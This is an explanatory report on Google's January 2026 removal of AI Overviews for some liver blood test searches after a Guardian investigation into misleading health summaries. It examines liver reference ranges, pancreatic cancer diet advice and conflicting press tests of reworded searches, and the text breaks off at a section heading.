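# Google's January 2026 removal of AI Overviews from some medical searches

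## What are AI Overviews, and what happened in January 2026?

In January 2026 Google stopped showing AI Overviews for some searches about liver blood tests. An AI Overview is a summary written by Google's Gemini model and shown at or near the top of the search results, usually with links to sources. On 2 January the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an investigation in which health experts called several of these summaries misleading or wrong. On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two searches about normal liver test results. Two days later, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reported that neither search still produced an overview. Google did not withdraw the feature from health searches in general, and according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that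 gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), a slightly reworded question could still bring up a summary.

The searches concerned liver function tests (LFTs), blood tests that help assess the liver by measuring enzymes, proteins and bilirubin (a waste product that the liver clears from the blood). A laboratory reports each result beside a reference range, the values it treats as normal, which can differ between laboratories and groups of patients. According to Gizmodo, The Guardian complained that the overviews listed numbers with little of this context.

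Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* in May that over 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month. Digiday's *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users* reported that the figure in July 2025 was over 2 billion, across more than 200 countries and territories, up from 1.5 billion a quarter earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, still used the July 2025 figure in August 2026. Google counts users of the whole feature, so none of these figures shows how many people read summaries about their health.

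### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google's systems decide for each search whether to show an AI Overview, and a search "triggers" an overview when it causes one to appear. Google's explainer *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) gives two conditions: the overview should add something to what people would already get from the search, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. The company also aims to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and it may withhold them where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical, as with breaking news. Google's documentation for site owners, *AI features and your website*, adds that searches often don't trigger an overview.

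These are aims, and neither document gives a threshold for "high confidence" or lists the health searches Google leaves out. Outsiders who want to know whether a particular wording triggers an overview have to run the search, as reporters did with the liver searches in January.

Next, the ranking systems that order ordinary search results fetch relevant, up-to-date pages from Google's index, and the AI system works from those pages instead of relying only on what the model learned in training. Google's 2026 guide *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The model may also run several related searches of its own at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the extra searches might cover the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove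 weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. An overview can therefore draw on pages that the user's own words would not have turned up.

A customised version of Gemini then writes the summary, and Google attaches links to pages that support it. These steps may not happen strictly in order, since testing confidence in a response presumably requires the response or a forecast of it. Google does not explain how it handles this. Google says in its 2025 explainer that it built the feature to show only information that high-quality web results support. It applies a higher bar to what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) searches, the topics where bad information can harm a person's health, finances or safety. For many of those searches, the overview also includes advice to consult an expert or verify the information.

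Google sometimes uses "grounding" as another name for retrieval. In discussions of accuracy, the word more usefully means how well the cited page supports a statement in the summary. Good grounding prevents much invention, but it does not make a summary complete. Google conceded in the 2025 explainer that overviews may misinterpret web content or miss context. Missing context is the obvious danger with a reference range, because a summary can copy every number correctly from a reputable page and still omit which patients the numbers apply to.

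*The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, says the Guardian also found that the same search could produce different summaries from different sources at different times. A reader, journalist or Google reviewer who returns to check a summary may therefore find a different one.

Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but after a search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links. Google also warns on the page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

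### Snippets, ordinary results and AI Mode

An ordinary search result is a link, usually with a short extract from the page. A featured snippet, an older search feature, shows a passage from one web page above the ordinary results. Automated systems choose the passage and can choose badly, but the reader can open the page and read it in full. In an AI Overview, a model writes new sentences, often based on several pages, so a reader who wants to check a sentence has to work out which of the links supports it.

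Google nevertheless compares AI Overviews with featured snippets. In May 2024 it said its own tests had found the accuracy of overviews "on par" with that of snippets, but it didn't publish a rate for either. It made the same comparison to the Guardian in January 2026.

AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search, which users choose to open. It began in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment, at first for paying subscribers, and by May 2026 it had over 1 billion monthly users, according to Pichai. Users can ask follow-up questions, and AI Mode keeps the context of earlier ones. Google designed it to give AI-written responses to far more searches than AI Overviews does. The two features may also use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different text and links. The absence of an overview for a search therefore doesn't indicate how AI Mode would answer it.

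The boundary between AI Overviews and AI Mode became less distinct during 2026. A phone user can now expand an overview, type a follow-up question and continue in AI Mode without starting again. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke of "one seamless search experience" across both. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches in October data from Similarweb, a web-traffic analytics company, and that overviews drove much of its growth. The January dispute, however, was about overviews, which appear whether or not the user wants an AI-written answer.

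### The errors of May 2024

Google had been through a similar episode before. It first released the feature as an experiment in May 2023 and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later, at its developer conference. Within days, users were posting strange results on social media. One overview gave a serious answer to a question about how many rocks a person should eat. Another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

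Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied in a blog post on 30 May 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) reported. The post, *AI Overviews: About last week*, is still Google's fullest account of how the feature goes wrong. Google argued that AI Overviews do not generally make things up in the way other AI products might. It said their errors usually come from misreading a search or a nuance of language on a web page, or from a shortage of good pages on the subject.

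Hardly anyone had asked the rocks question before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious pages dealt with it, a gap that people who work in search call a "data void". A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview linked to the company's website and presented the joke as fact. Google traced advice like the glue answer to discussion forums, where sarcastic and trolling posts are mixed with real experience. It also complained of faked screenshots, including some of dangerous answers about smoking in pregnancy and about depression that it said had never appeared.

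Google listed several of the "more than a dozen" technical changes it had made. It improved the detection of nonsensical searches, limited the use of satire and humour as sources, and cut back the use of forum posts and other user-generated content where they could mislead. It also restricted when overviews would appear, which it calls triggering, for searches where they had not proved helpful. Google wrote only that, for health, it had "launched additional triggering refinements to enhance our quality protections". It did not specify in the post which health searches these affected or what test its systems would apply to them.

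Two other statements in the post are relevant to the January 2026 removals. Google said that it works on updates that help broad sets of searches, including ones it has not seen yet, rather than simply fixing searches one by one. It also said that it separately takes down individual overviews that break its content policies, and that it had found such violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique searches that showed an overview. That figure is not an error rate, because it covers only what Google found and classed as a violation, and it might leave out a summary with a wrong or badly explained blood value.

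The limits on health searches seem to have loosened quickly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Showing More Health Related AI Overviews*, published on 25 June 2024, described a cutback in health overviews after the launch errors and a return that began the previous weekend. It relied on a few practitioners' observations and the writer's own searches, and overviews still did not appear for some of the more serious subjects, such as heart attacks and cancers. Google later announced at The Check Up, its annual health event, that overviews would cover "thousands more health topics", according to *Google expands AI Overviews for health-related searches*, a blog post by the marketing firm Engage Web.

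Even after the 2024 refinements, medical searches were more likely than most to bring up an AI Overview by the time of the Guardian's investigation. Search Engine Journal reported that the search-data company Ahrefs examined 146 million results pages and found that 44.1% of medical YMYL ("Your Money or Your Life") searches triggered an overview, more than double the rate across the whole dataset.

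### January 2026, day by day

- **Friday 2 January.** The Guardian published its first investigation; the date comes from the summary posted by Patient Safety Learning (2026), a British charity. Search Engine Journal describes the method: the newspaper ran a range of health searches and showed the resulting overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. Google disputed the findings and objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". The episode also has an entry under that date in a public monitor of AI incidents, the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), whose own summary is AI-generated.

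- **Sunday 11 January.** The Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for two searches, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests". Gizmodo is the source here for what the newspaper wrote. The technology site The Verge ran its own story the same day, which survives in a copy, The Verge Today's *Google pulls alarming dangerous medical ai overviews* (2026). It described the overviews for questions like these as disabled "as of this morning". Google declined to discuss the specific removal with the Guardian, but its spokesperson Davis Thompson gave The Verge a general defence of the feature's quality.

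- **Monday 12 January.** Android Authority reported that Google had acted only on the specific search terms that the investigation had flagged. Its example of a reworded search that still produced a summary was second-hand: it came from the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, by way of the Guardian.

- **Tuesday 13 January.** Gizmodo reported that, as of that morning, the two searches no longer showed an AI Overview. Users saw short excerpts from traditional search results instead, though Gizmodo does not specify whether these were featured snippets or the extracts under ordinary links. Google also sent Gizmodo a statement in which it defended the accuracy of many of the summaries.

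Neither Gizmodo nor Android Authority gives the date of the change. Both describe it as a quiet removal that followed the newspaper's findings, which places it between 2 and 11 January.

Gizmodo pointed out that other companies were moving into health at the same time. OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, and had said that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT a health question. On 12 January, Anthropic announced tools that let patients give its Claude chatbot access to their lab results and have them explained in plain language. Patients choose to use these services, whereas the liver summaries had appeared in response to an ordinary Google search.

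## What was wrong with the health summaries the Guardian examined?

The Guardian's reviewers objected to AI Overviews about psychosis, eating disorders, liver blood tests, diet in pancreatic cancer and tests for vaginal cancer. Much of the press coverage called these summaries "misleading", which can mean either that a summary contains a false statement, such as the wrong test for a disease, or that its statements are all accurate but it leaves out a fact that changes what a patient should do.

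### How the Guardian tested the summaries

The Guardian asked charities and clinicians to review search results, which is a sensible way to find bad summaries. A charity that answers patients' questions every day will recognise dangerous advice quickly, and one bad answer to a common question is worth reporting even if thousands of others are fine. The quotations in Search Engine Journal, Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* and Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) are second-hand, because the reviewers gave their comments to the Guardian.

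The method can't produce an error rate. None of those three outlets reports how many searches the Guardian ran or how many summaries its reviewers approved. Without those numbers, readers can't tell a scandalous error rate, such as five in ten, from one that might be better than most health websites manage, such as five in ten thousand. Even a full count might not represent ordinary searches, since reporters presumably chose subjects where a mistake would hurt someone. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a sample of the searches people really make, a complete copy of each overview, and reviewers who mark good and bad answers against the same standard. Larger studies attempt something closer to this.

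In the published accounts, only one charity judges each example, so it is also unclear how far a second reviewer would have agreed. This matters a good deal for the pancreatic diet summary, because hospitals and charities give patients different advice on diet, but hardly at all for the vaginal cancer summary.

Google's objection that many of the screenshots were incomplete matters more for some findings than others. A cropped image is enough to show that a summary names the wrong test, but a reviewer has to see the whole text to know that a warning is missing. The liver complaint was largely about missing context, so it depends more on whether the screenshots were complete.

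The Guardian also could not measure harm. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The reviewers' warnings about missed appointments and failed treatment may well be right, but they are predictions based on clinical knowledge, since nobody has counted the patients affected.

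### What liver blood tests measure

The liver summaries answered the question of what the normal range is, but the Guardian, as quoted by Tom's Guide, found that they did not allow for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Neither Tom's Guide nor Health Tech World reproduces the numbers, so their readers cannot check whether any were wrong.

"Liver function test" is a slightly misleading name. *Guidelines on the management of abnormal liver blood tests* (Newsome, Cramb and colleagues, 2017), the British Society of Gastroenterology's guidance, uses the term "liver blood tests" instead because the usual abnormality is a raised enzyme, which indicates injury more than poor function. The best-known enzyme is alanine aminotransferase (ALT), which leaks from liver cells into the blood when they are damaged or die. Aspartate aminotransferase (AST) behaves similarly, but muscle also contains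 plenty of it, so a heart attack can raise its level in the blood.

Alkaline phosphatase (ALP) comes mainly from the bile ducts and bone. If a patient's ALP is high, a doctor can check whether the liver is responsible by measuring gamma-glutamyltransferase (GGT), an enzyme that bone does not contain. Bilirubin and albumin, a protein that only the liver makes, give more information about liver function, but abnormal levels do not always mean that the liver is working poorly. Sepsis and some kidney disease can lower albumin, and the most common cause of an isolated high bilirubin is Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition.

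The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* includes a complaint about layout from Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust. She said the overviews listed tests in bold, so readers could easily miss that the numbers might not be the right ones for their own test. Her complaint has some weight because hospitals do not all include the same tests in the standard panel. A patient whose printout shows ALT and ALP, for example, may find a figure for AST in the overview and compare it with the wrong result.

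### How laboratories arrive at "normal"

A reference range is commonly set by testing apparently healthy people and taking the central 95% of their results, according to *Mild Hypertransaminasemia in Primary Care*, a review of mildly raised liver enzymes. The top 2.5% and bottom 2.5% therefore fall outside the range, even though nothing may be wrong with them. If a healthy person takes five such tests, and the results vary independently, the chance of at least one "abnormal" value is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Liver test results tend to move together somewhat, so the real figure will differ, but a stray result outside the range is common.

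The range depends heavily on who counts as healthy. *Updated Reference Limits for Liver Blood Tests* (Åberg, Jula and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a Finnish health survey. Among all 5,412 adults in the sample, the upper limit for ALT (the value that 97.5% of people fall below) was 84 units per litre (U/L) for men and 50 for women. The researchers then excluded people with signs of liver disease, heavy drinkers, overweight people, people with diabetes, and those taking drugs that can damage the liver, among others. In the 396 people who remained, the limits fell to 57 for men and 35 for women. Typical values changed much less because the exclusions mostly removed people with very high results.

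Those stricter limits are somewhat uncertain. Only 226 women and 137 men in the healthiest group had an ALT result, so only about six women and three men were above the cut-offs. When the researchers used a different statistical method, the limits became 47 and 31.

Laboratories also use different instruments and methods, so their upper limits for ALT vary widely. *Low Alanine Aminotransferase Cut-Off for Predicting Liver Outcomes*, a population study of ALT and later liver disease, reports upper limits from 35 to 79 U/L for men and from 31 to 55 U/L for women. A patient's nationality probably matters partly because it affects which laboratory and national guideline apply.

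The effects of sex and age differ from test to test. Men have a higher limit than women for ALT, but in the healthiest Finnish group women had the higher limit for GGT, at 75 compared with 48 for men. Growing bones raise ALP in children. In pregnancy, the placenta adds to ALP and albumin often falls, so a pregnant woman who compares her results with a general adult range could mistake these two expected changes for signs of disease.

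### One woman's result against five limits

If a woman with an ALT result of 38 U/L searched for the normal range, many pages would give her the conventional cut-off of 40 for both sexes, and she would conclude that her result was normal. Kwo, Cohen and Lim's *ACG Clinical Guideline* (2017), from the American College of Gastroenterology, puts the upper limit for a healthy woman at 19 to 25 and recommends that doctors assess anything higher, so her result is at least 50% over that limit.

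Her result would also be normal under some other published limits and high under others. *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)*, an account of an automated system for following up liver tests, gives a local laboratory limit of 55 for everyone. It also cites a proposal, based on more than 9,000 people, to set the limit at 42 for men and 30 for women.

| Upper limit for ALT (U/L) | Men | Women | A woman's result of 38 |
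|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cut-off, in *Low Alanine Aminotransferase Cut-Off* | 40 | 40 | Within the limit |
| Local laboratory limit, in *Intelligent Liver Function Testing* | 55 | 55 | Within the limit |
| *ACG Clinical Guideline* | 29–33 | 19–25 | Above |
| Proposal cited in *Intelligent Liver Function Testing* | 42 | 30 | Above |
| Åberg and colleagues, healthiest group | 57 | 35 | Above |

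Her result of 38 is above normal by all three sex-specific limits but normal by both general limits. It does not mean that she has liver disease, but a doctor who knows her weight, drinking, medicines and earlier results might want to investigate further. The laboratory that reports 55 as its ordinary limit uses 30 as the threshold for further investigation in its automated system, so even within one laboratory, a result reported as normal can still call for investigation.

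Matney Lloyd and Bocsi, two pathologists in Colorado, cite a 2017 critique of the American limits by Panteghini and colleagues, whose title refers to "a potential for overdiagnosis". If the woman's result were 28, only the American guideline in the table would flag her. An overview that replaced 40 with 25 would therefore fix one problem but risk overdiagnosis. It would probably be safer to send readers to the range on their own report and explain why a doctor might use a lower one.

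A summary could also copy the American guideline accurately and still mislead readers. The guideline's abstract states that a healthy ALT level "ranges from" 19 to 25 for women. These figures are a range of proposed upper limits, but a reader could easily mistake 19 for a lower limit. The median among the healthiest Finnish women was 14, so anyone who made that mistake would classify at least half of them as abnormally low. There is no evidence that Google's overview made this mistake, but linking to a reputable source would not prevent it.

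### Why serious liver disease can come with normal results

The British Liver Trust's most serious objection was that the summaries could falsely reassure patients. Its chief executive, Pamela Healy, called them "alarming" and warned that people with serious liver disease might think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments, according to Health Tech World. Hebditch added that the overviews did not include a warning that a person can have serious disease despite normal results.

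Clinical evidence supports them on the medical facts. ALT in the blood reflects current liver injury, while the danger in chronic liver disease comes largely from scar tissue (fibrosis) that has built up over years, and eventually from cirrhosis, its most advanced stage. A badly scarred liver may release little ALT. *Quality Standards for the Management of NAFLD*, British recommendations on non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, notes that ALT typically falls as fibrosis progresses and that patients with cirrhosis often have a normal level.

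Tests of function can also stay normal for a long time, because the liver has a lot of spare capacity. Newsome and colleagues explain that it usually has to lose more than 70% of its ability to make proteins before the blood clots noticeably more slowly. They use two patients to show why results need context. The first has an ALT of 80, which is high according to a table of normal values, but feels well on a statin and should keep taking it. The second has end-stage alcohol-related liver disease and may have weeks to live, despite an ALT of 30, which the same table would list as normal.

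ALT can miss serious liver disease. In a study of 223 people with biopsy-confirmed fatty liver disease, cited in the *Quality Standards*, an ALT above twice the upper limit picked up only 40% of those with advanced fibrosis and also flagged 42% of those without it. *Clinical and histopathological features of chronic hepatitis B*, a 2026 study, applied strict limits of 30 for men and 19 for women. These limits hardly separated patients by liver damage, as 129 of the 202 patients below them (64%) had at least moderate liver inflammation or fibrosis, against 72% of those above. Both studies looked at people who already had a liver disease, however, and the proportions would be far lower in the general public.

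In the Finnish research, Åberg and colleagues followed 20,423 people who had no known liver disease at the start. Among those with a normal ALT, only 0.3% developed a serious liver condition such as cirrhosis or liver cancer within ten years. A normal result is therefore usually good news for a healthy person. But because normal results are so common, 68 of the 104 people who later developed serious liver disease had started with a normal ALT.

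A list of normal values would rightly reassure most readers but falsely reassure some of those most at risk. People at risk are likely to be over-represented among those who search for liver test ranges, since many searches are made because a doctor has ordered the test. The British guideline advises doctors to interpret an abnormal result only after reviewing the patient's earlier results, medical history and current condition. Google's systems had none of this information when they answered a search for just the normal range.

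A list without context can also alarm people needlessly, a risk the charities stressed less. In 2016 a Birmingham hospital trust received about 131,000 requests for liver tests from local general practices, and 30% of them produced at least one abnormal value. In a Scottish study, only 3.9% of people with an abnormal ALT or AST were diagnosed with significant liver disease within five years.

On the published evidence, the liver summaries were true but incomplete. This is a serious fault because the missing information determines whether the numbers apply to the reader.

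### Should people with pancreatic cancer avoid fatty food?

Another overview suggested that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat foods and listed examples. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect". She told the Guardian that a patient who followed the advice might take in too few calories, struggle to gain weight, and become too weak for chemotherapy or for surgery that could save their life.

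Her objection depends on how the disease affects digestion. The pancreas makes enzymes that break down food, including fat, and sends them to the gut through a duct. A tumour can block that duct, particularly when it grows in the head of the pancreas. Fat then passes through the body undigested, which can cause bloating, pain, oily stools and weight loss. Doctors call this pancreatic exocrine insufficiency. *Pancreatic exocrine insufficiency* (de la Iglesia, Vujasinovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it affects 50–90% of people with pancreatic cancer, depending on the tumour's stage and position.

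Avoiding fat removes a major source of calories for someone who is already losing weight, although patients who get ill from fatty meals may well feel better in the short run if they eat less fat. The standard treatment is to replace the missing enzymes with capsules that the patient takes with food. De la Iglesia and colleagues give a usual adult starting dose of 40,000–50,000 units of lipase, the enzyme that digests fat, with a main meal and about half that with a snack, though people with pancreatic cancer may need more. They consider fat restriction "generally unnecessary" once the dose is adequate, and they warn that very restrictive diets can backfire in malnourished patients.

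British advice to patients is blunter. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* (2025) tells readers that there are no foods they should avoid because of the cancer. It advises those who have lost weight to avoid low-fat and "diet" products, choose full-fat milk, yoghurt and butter, and take more enzymes with fattier meals. The charity updated that page in March 2025, months before the dispute, so Jewell was repeating established advice. *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a leaflet from the British hospice Dorothy House, answers "NO" to the question of whether to follow a low-fat diet.

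Google defended the overview to Tom's Guide, saying that the subject was "nuanced depending on the patient's individual situation" and that the overview went into more detail about different types of fatty food. It also said that the overview accurately cited reputable sources, including Johns Hopkins University and a pancreatic cancer organisation that cited Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

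A summariser could find respectable support for telling people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. UCLA Health's *People diagnosed with pancreatic cancer face added challenge* lists high-fat meats and cheeses among the foods to avoid, and a specialist there warns that fried or greasy food can make symptoms worse. The same page recommends nut butters, which are high in fat, so its advice is more about the kind of fat than the total. The American Institute for Cancer Research's page, which drew on a specialist dietitian, says some patients need to avoid excess fat because they lack enzymes.

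But matching the cited pages is a weak defence when those pages differ from current clinical guidance. *Clinical Practice Update on the Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Management*, an expert review from April 2026, covers the patients for whom AICR suggests caution. It recommends that people with exocrine insufficiency not restrict their total fat intake and that they treat the poor absorption with enough enzymes. The qualifications in current guidance mostly concern enzyme dose and the patient's weight. The advice to "avoid high-fat foods" gets the order of treatment wrong, because it changes the diet before anyone has treated the cause.

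The advice might even hide the insufficiency. De la Iglesia and colleagues point out that patients who cut down on fat may have no symptoms of it. A patient who followed the overview's advice could therefore lose the symptoms that would have led a doctor to prescribe enzymes, and go on losing weight. Undertreatment is already common. In a large American study that they cite, only 21.9% of patients with pancreatic cancer filled a prescription for enzymes, and 5.5% received an adequate dose.

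The patient leaflets sound more confident than the evidence warrants. The April review found no adequate studies of how fat restriction affects patients' outcomes. Cohort studies suggest that enzyme treatment may stabilise weight and help patients tolerate cancer therapy, but de la Iglesia and colleagues note the lack of randomised trials. Jewell's argument that eating less fat leads to fewer calories and then to failed treatment is plausible at each step, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

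*AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, from the market research company EMARKETER, says the overview's advice "isn't wrong but lacks crucial context", because patients could end up eating too little during treatment. That seems too generous. The overview would have been true but incomplete if it had explained that fatty food can worsen symptoms in some patients. As a general instruction to people with pancreatic cancer, the advice contradicts current guidance, so Jewell is closer to right. "Completely incorrect" still goes slightly too far, since a patient with troublesome symptoms may have a good reason to limit some foods on a dietitian's advice.

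### Vaginal cancer, psychosis and eating disorders

The overview for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests" listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. A pap test, or cervical smear, screens for cervical cancer. Athena Lamnisos, chief executive of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, called the listing "completely wrong information". EMARKETER, which partly defended the dietary advice, also described the listing as false.

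This is the clearest false statement among the examples that the press described in any detail. More context would not have helped unless it corrected the statement. The likely danger is that a woman with symptoms will rule out vaginal cancer because she recently had a clear smear.

When the Tom's Guide reporter repeated the search after the Guardian's investigation, Google still showed an overview, but this one made the distinction about pap tests. Google may have corrected the error, but overviews vary between searches, so a single later result can't show whether the wrong version could still appear.

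The mental health examples are the hardest to judge. Stephen Buckley, head of information at the mental health charity Mind, said some of the summaries on psychosis, eating disorders and similar conditions gave "very dangerous advice". In his view they were wrong, did harm or might put people off getting help. That description covers false statements as well as true ones that might discourage a patient. Search Engine Journal repeats his criticism without quoting any summary. Buckley's expertise is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but without the text an outsider cannot tell which of these faults he found in which summary.

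## Which searches lost their summaries, and did reworded searches still show them?

The press named only two searches that lost their AI Overviews. One was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", and the other asked the same question about "liver function tests". Google hasn't published a list, so there may be others. Reporters also tried two shorter versions, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", and got different results at different times. The evidence comes from a handful of tests, most of which were probably a single search by one person on one day.

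### The reported tests

The Guardian's results are taken here from a fairly full second-hand account by the technology site TechBriefly. The two full questions no longer showed an overview, but both "lft" searches initially did. TechBriefly adds that TechCrunch, an American technology site, tried the variants several hours after the Guardian's article came out and found no overviews.

Gizmodo, Tom's Guide and The Verge ran the searches themselves; The Verge's check is in O'Brien's *Google pulls AI overviews for some medical searches* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information* has the weakest evidence, a mention that unnamed users sometimes still got summaries when they reworded their searches.

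| Search wording | Who tested | When | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what is the normal range for liver blood tests"; the same question with "function" for "blood" | The Guardian | Before its 2 January investigation | An AI Overview |
| The same two questions | The Guardian | Before its 11 January article | No overview |
| "lft reference range"; "lft test reference range" | The Guardian | Before its 11 January article | An AI Overview |
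| Questions "like" "what is the normal range for liver blood tests?" | O'Brien, The Verge | Morning of 11 January | No overview |
| "lft reference range"; "lft test reference range" | TechCrunch, according to TechBriefly | Several hours after the 11 January article | No overview; AI Mode on offer |
| Both full questions | Gizmodo | Morning of 13 January | No overview; short excerpts from ordinary results |
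| "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" | Tom's Guide | Undated, after the 11 January article | No overview |
| A search for vaginal cancer symptoms | Tom's Guide | Undated, after the 11 January article | An AI Overview, now correct about pap tests |
| Unspecified rewordings | Unnamed users, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Undated | "Sometimes" an overview |

Tom's Guide gives no date for its tests, but its article quotes Google's reply about the removals, so it must have been published after the Guardian's second article.

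The searches may not have been reported word for word. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* prints the second question with "test" in the singular. The Guardian searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests", while the Tom's Guide reporter describes "searching for vaginal cancer symptoms", which may or may not be what he typed. These differences matter because one possible explanation is that Google blocked specific phrases, in which case a missing "s" could change the result.

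### Why the accounts conflict

On 12 January, Android Authority wrote in the present tense that reworded searches still produced AI Overviews, and eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026) reported that "slightly different search terms still trigger the same dangerous summaries". But TechCrunch had already found no overviews for the variants within hours of the Guardian's article.

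The order of events explains most of the disagreement between reports. Dataconomy, another technology site, reports that reworded searches still produced summaries before the Guardian's article went live, but not several hours after it. Business Standard, in a story marked as updated, says the variants "initially continued to appear". Neither Android Authority nor eWeek describes a test of its own, so both were probably repeating the Guardian's finding after it had gone out of date. *Abortion Pill Safety Decisions by FDA Were Science-Based, New JAMA Study Finds*, a newsletter from the American health policy organisation KFF, also covered the Google story. Later in January it still told readers that similar prompts could trigger summaries, but it describes no new test and was probably repeating the same finding.

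The reports in TechBriefly, Storyboard18 and Dataconomy that reworded searches had stopped showing summaries are probably all based on one TechCrunch reporter's searches. Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, credits the result to "independent checks", but its account matches TechBriefly's, including the detail that Google still offered AI Mode, so it is almost certainly describing the TechCrunch test. Dataconomy doesn't say who ran the searches.

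If the unnamed users mentioned in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East did see overviews after 11 January, reworded searches were still producing them for some people. But the article doesn't say who the users were, what they typed or when, and it may be a loose retelling of the Guardian's test.

Outlets also disagree about who found that reworded searches still showed summaries. Android Authority credits Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, while TechBriefly, Business Standard and Storyboard18 credit the Guardian's reporters. Hebditch commented on the removal in the Guardian's coverage, so Android Authority probably credited her with the newspaper's test by mistake. No other outlet mentions a separate search by the charity, which would be a second observation of summaries still appearing.

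Android Authority and eWeek also go too far in calling the variants' summaries "the same" ones, since no outlet printed the summaries' text. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, measured how much small edits to a search change the pages that an overview cites, using a similarity score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). Two runs of an identical search scored 0.69. A cosmetic edit, such as spelling out an abbreviation or adding a question mark, lowered the score to 0.49. Summaries with less similar sources also tended to have less similar text. An overview for "lft reference range" could therefore have had different numbers from the original, and better or worse caveats.

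England's NHS Knowledge and Library Services found the same problem when it asked 13 volunteers to try AI Overviews and AI Mode. Minor changes in wording altered the emphasis, format and sources of the summaries, and even an unchanged question gave varying results. The service advises staff who use these summaries to record the exact query, the date and the output. The January coverage usually gives the exact query and gives an approximate date, but it omits the text of the summaries that reworded searches produced, so nobody can now check whether they were misleading.

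### When did the two summaries disappear?

The Guardian's report is dated Sunday 11 January, but Google may have removed the summaries earlier. O'Brien's phrase "as of this morning" gives only the time of his check. None of the coverage includes a test of the two questions from the days between the Guardian's articles of 2 and 11 January. Google could have switched the summaries off on any of those days, and not necessarily both at once.

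Even the start of that period is slightly uncertain. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says the searches stopped producing overviews after the Guardian published. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* says Google acted after the newspaper presented its findings to the company. Google had responded to those findings before the first article appeared, so on that account it could have acted before 2 January. This seems less likely, since the newspaper would then have taken more than a week to notice.

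The change to the reworded searches got less attention but is easier to date. It happened between the Guardian's last check and TechCrunch's first, which were perhaps a day apart if the Guardian checked shortly before publishing.

### How might Google have switched them off?

Google has not disclosed its method. The simplest possibility is that it blocked overviews for the exact wording of the two questions. This fits the Guardian's finding that the wordings it had complained about no longer produced overviews, while close variations still did. It would also explain the TechCrunch result if Google blocked the two "lft" searches after the Guardian printed them, which is plausible because the article listed searches Google had missed.

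The wordings that lost their overviews also suggest a deliberate block. Google normally shows overviews more often for full questions than for keywords. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 real questions and used a model to reduce each to keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". In December 2025, a month before the removals, the questions triggered an overview 86.2% of the time and the keyword versions 76.5%.

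*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a much larger gap in trending American searches that spring, with overviews appearing for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. The December figures are the better guide because the paper's sample was mostly sport and entertainment and it did not compare matched wordings. In both studies, questions showed overviews more often than other searches, but the liver searches showed the reverse. The full questions had no overview, while "lft reference range" still had one. This single reversal could be chance, but a block on the two published questions would produce the same result.

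A wider block applied in stages would look much the same to outsiders. Google may have decided to stop showing overviews for any search about normal liver results, started with the reported questions, and extended the block as its systems got better at recognising other wordings. Or it may have made one change that took hours or days to reach all its servers. In either case, the Guardian would have tested the variants before the block reached them.

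To tell whether Google had blocked the whole subject or only a list of phrases, one could try wordings that no newspaper had printed, such as "normal ALT level for women" or "is bilirubin of 25 high". If those had also lost their overviews, Google had blocked the subject, but if they still showed summaries, it had probably blocked only the phrases. None of the outlets reports trying this, though it would have taken a few minutes and told readers more than rechecking the two original questions.

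#### Differences between countries, accounts and devices

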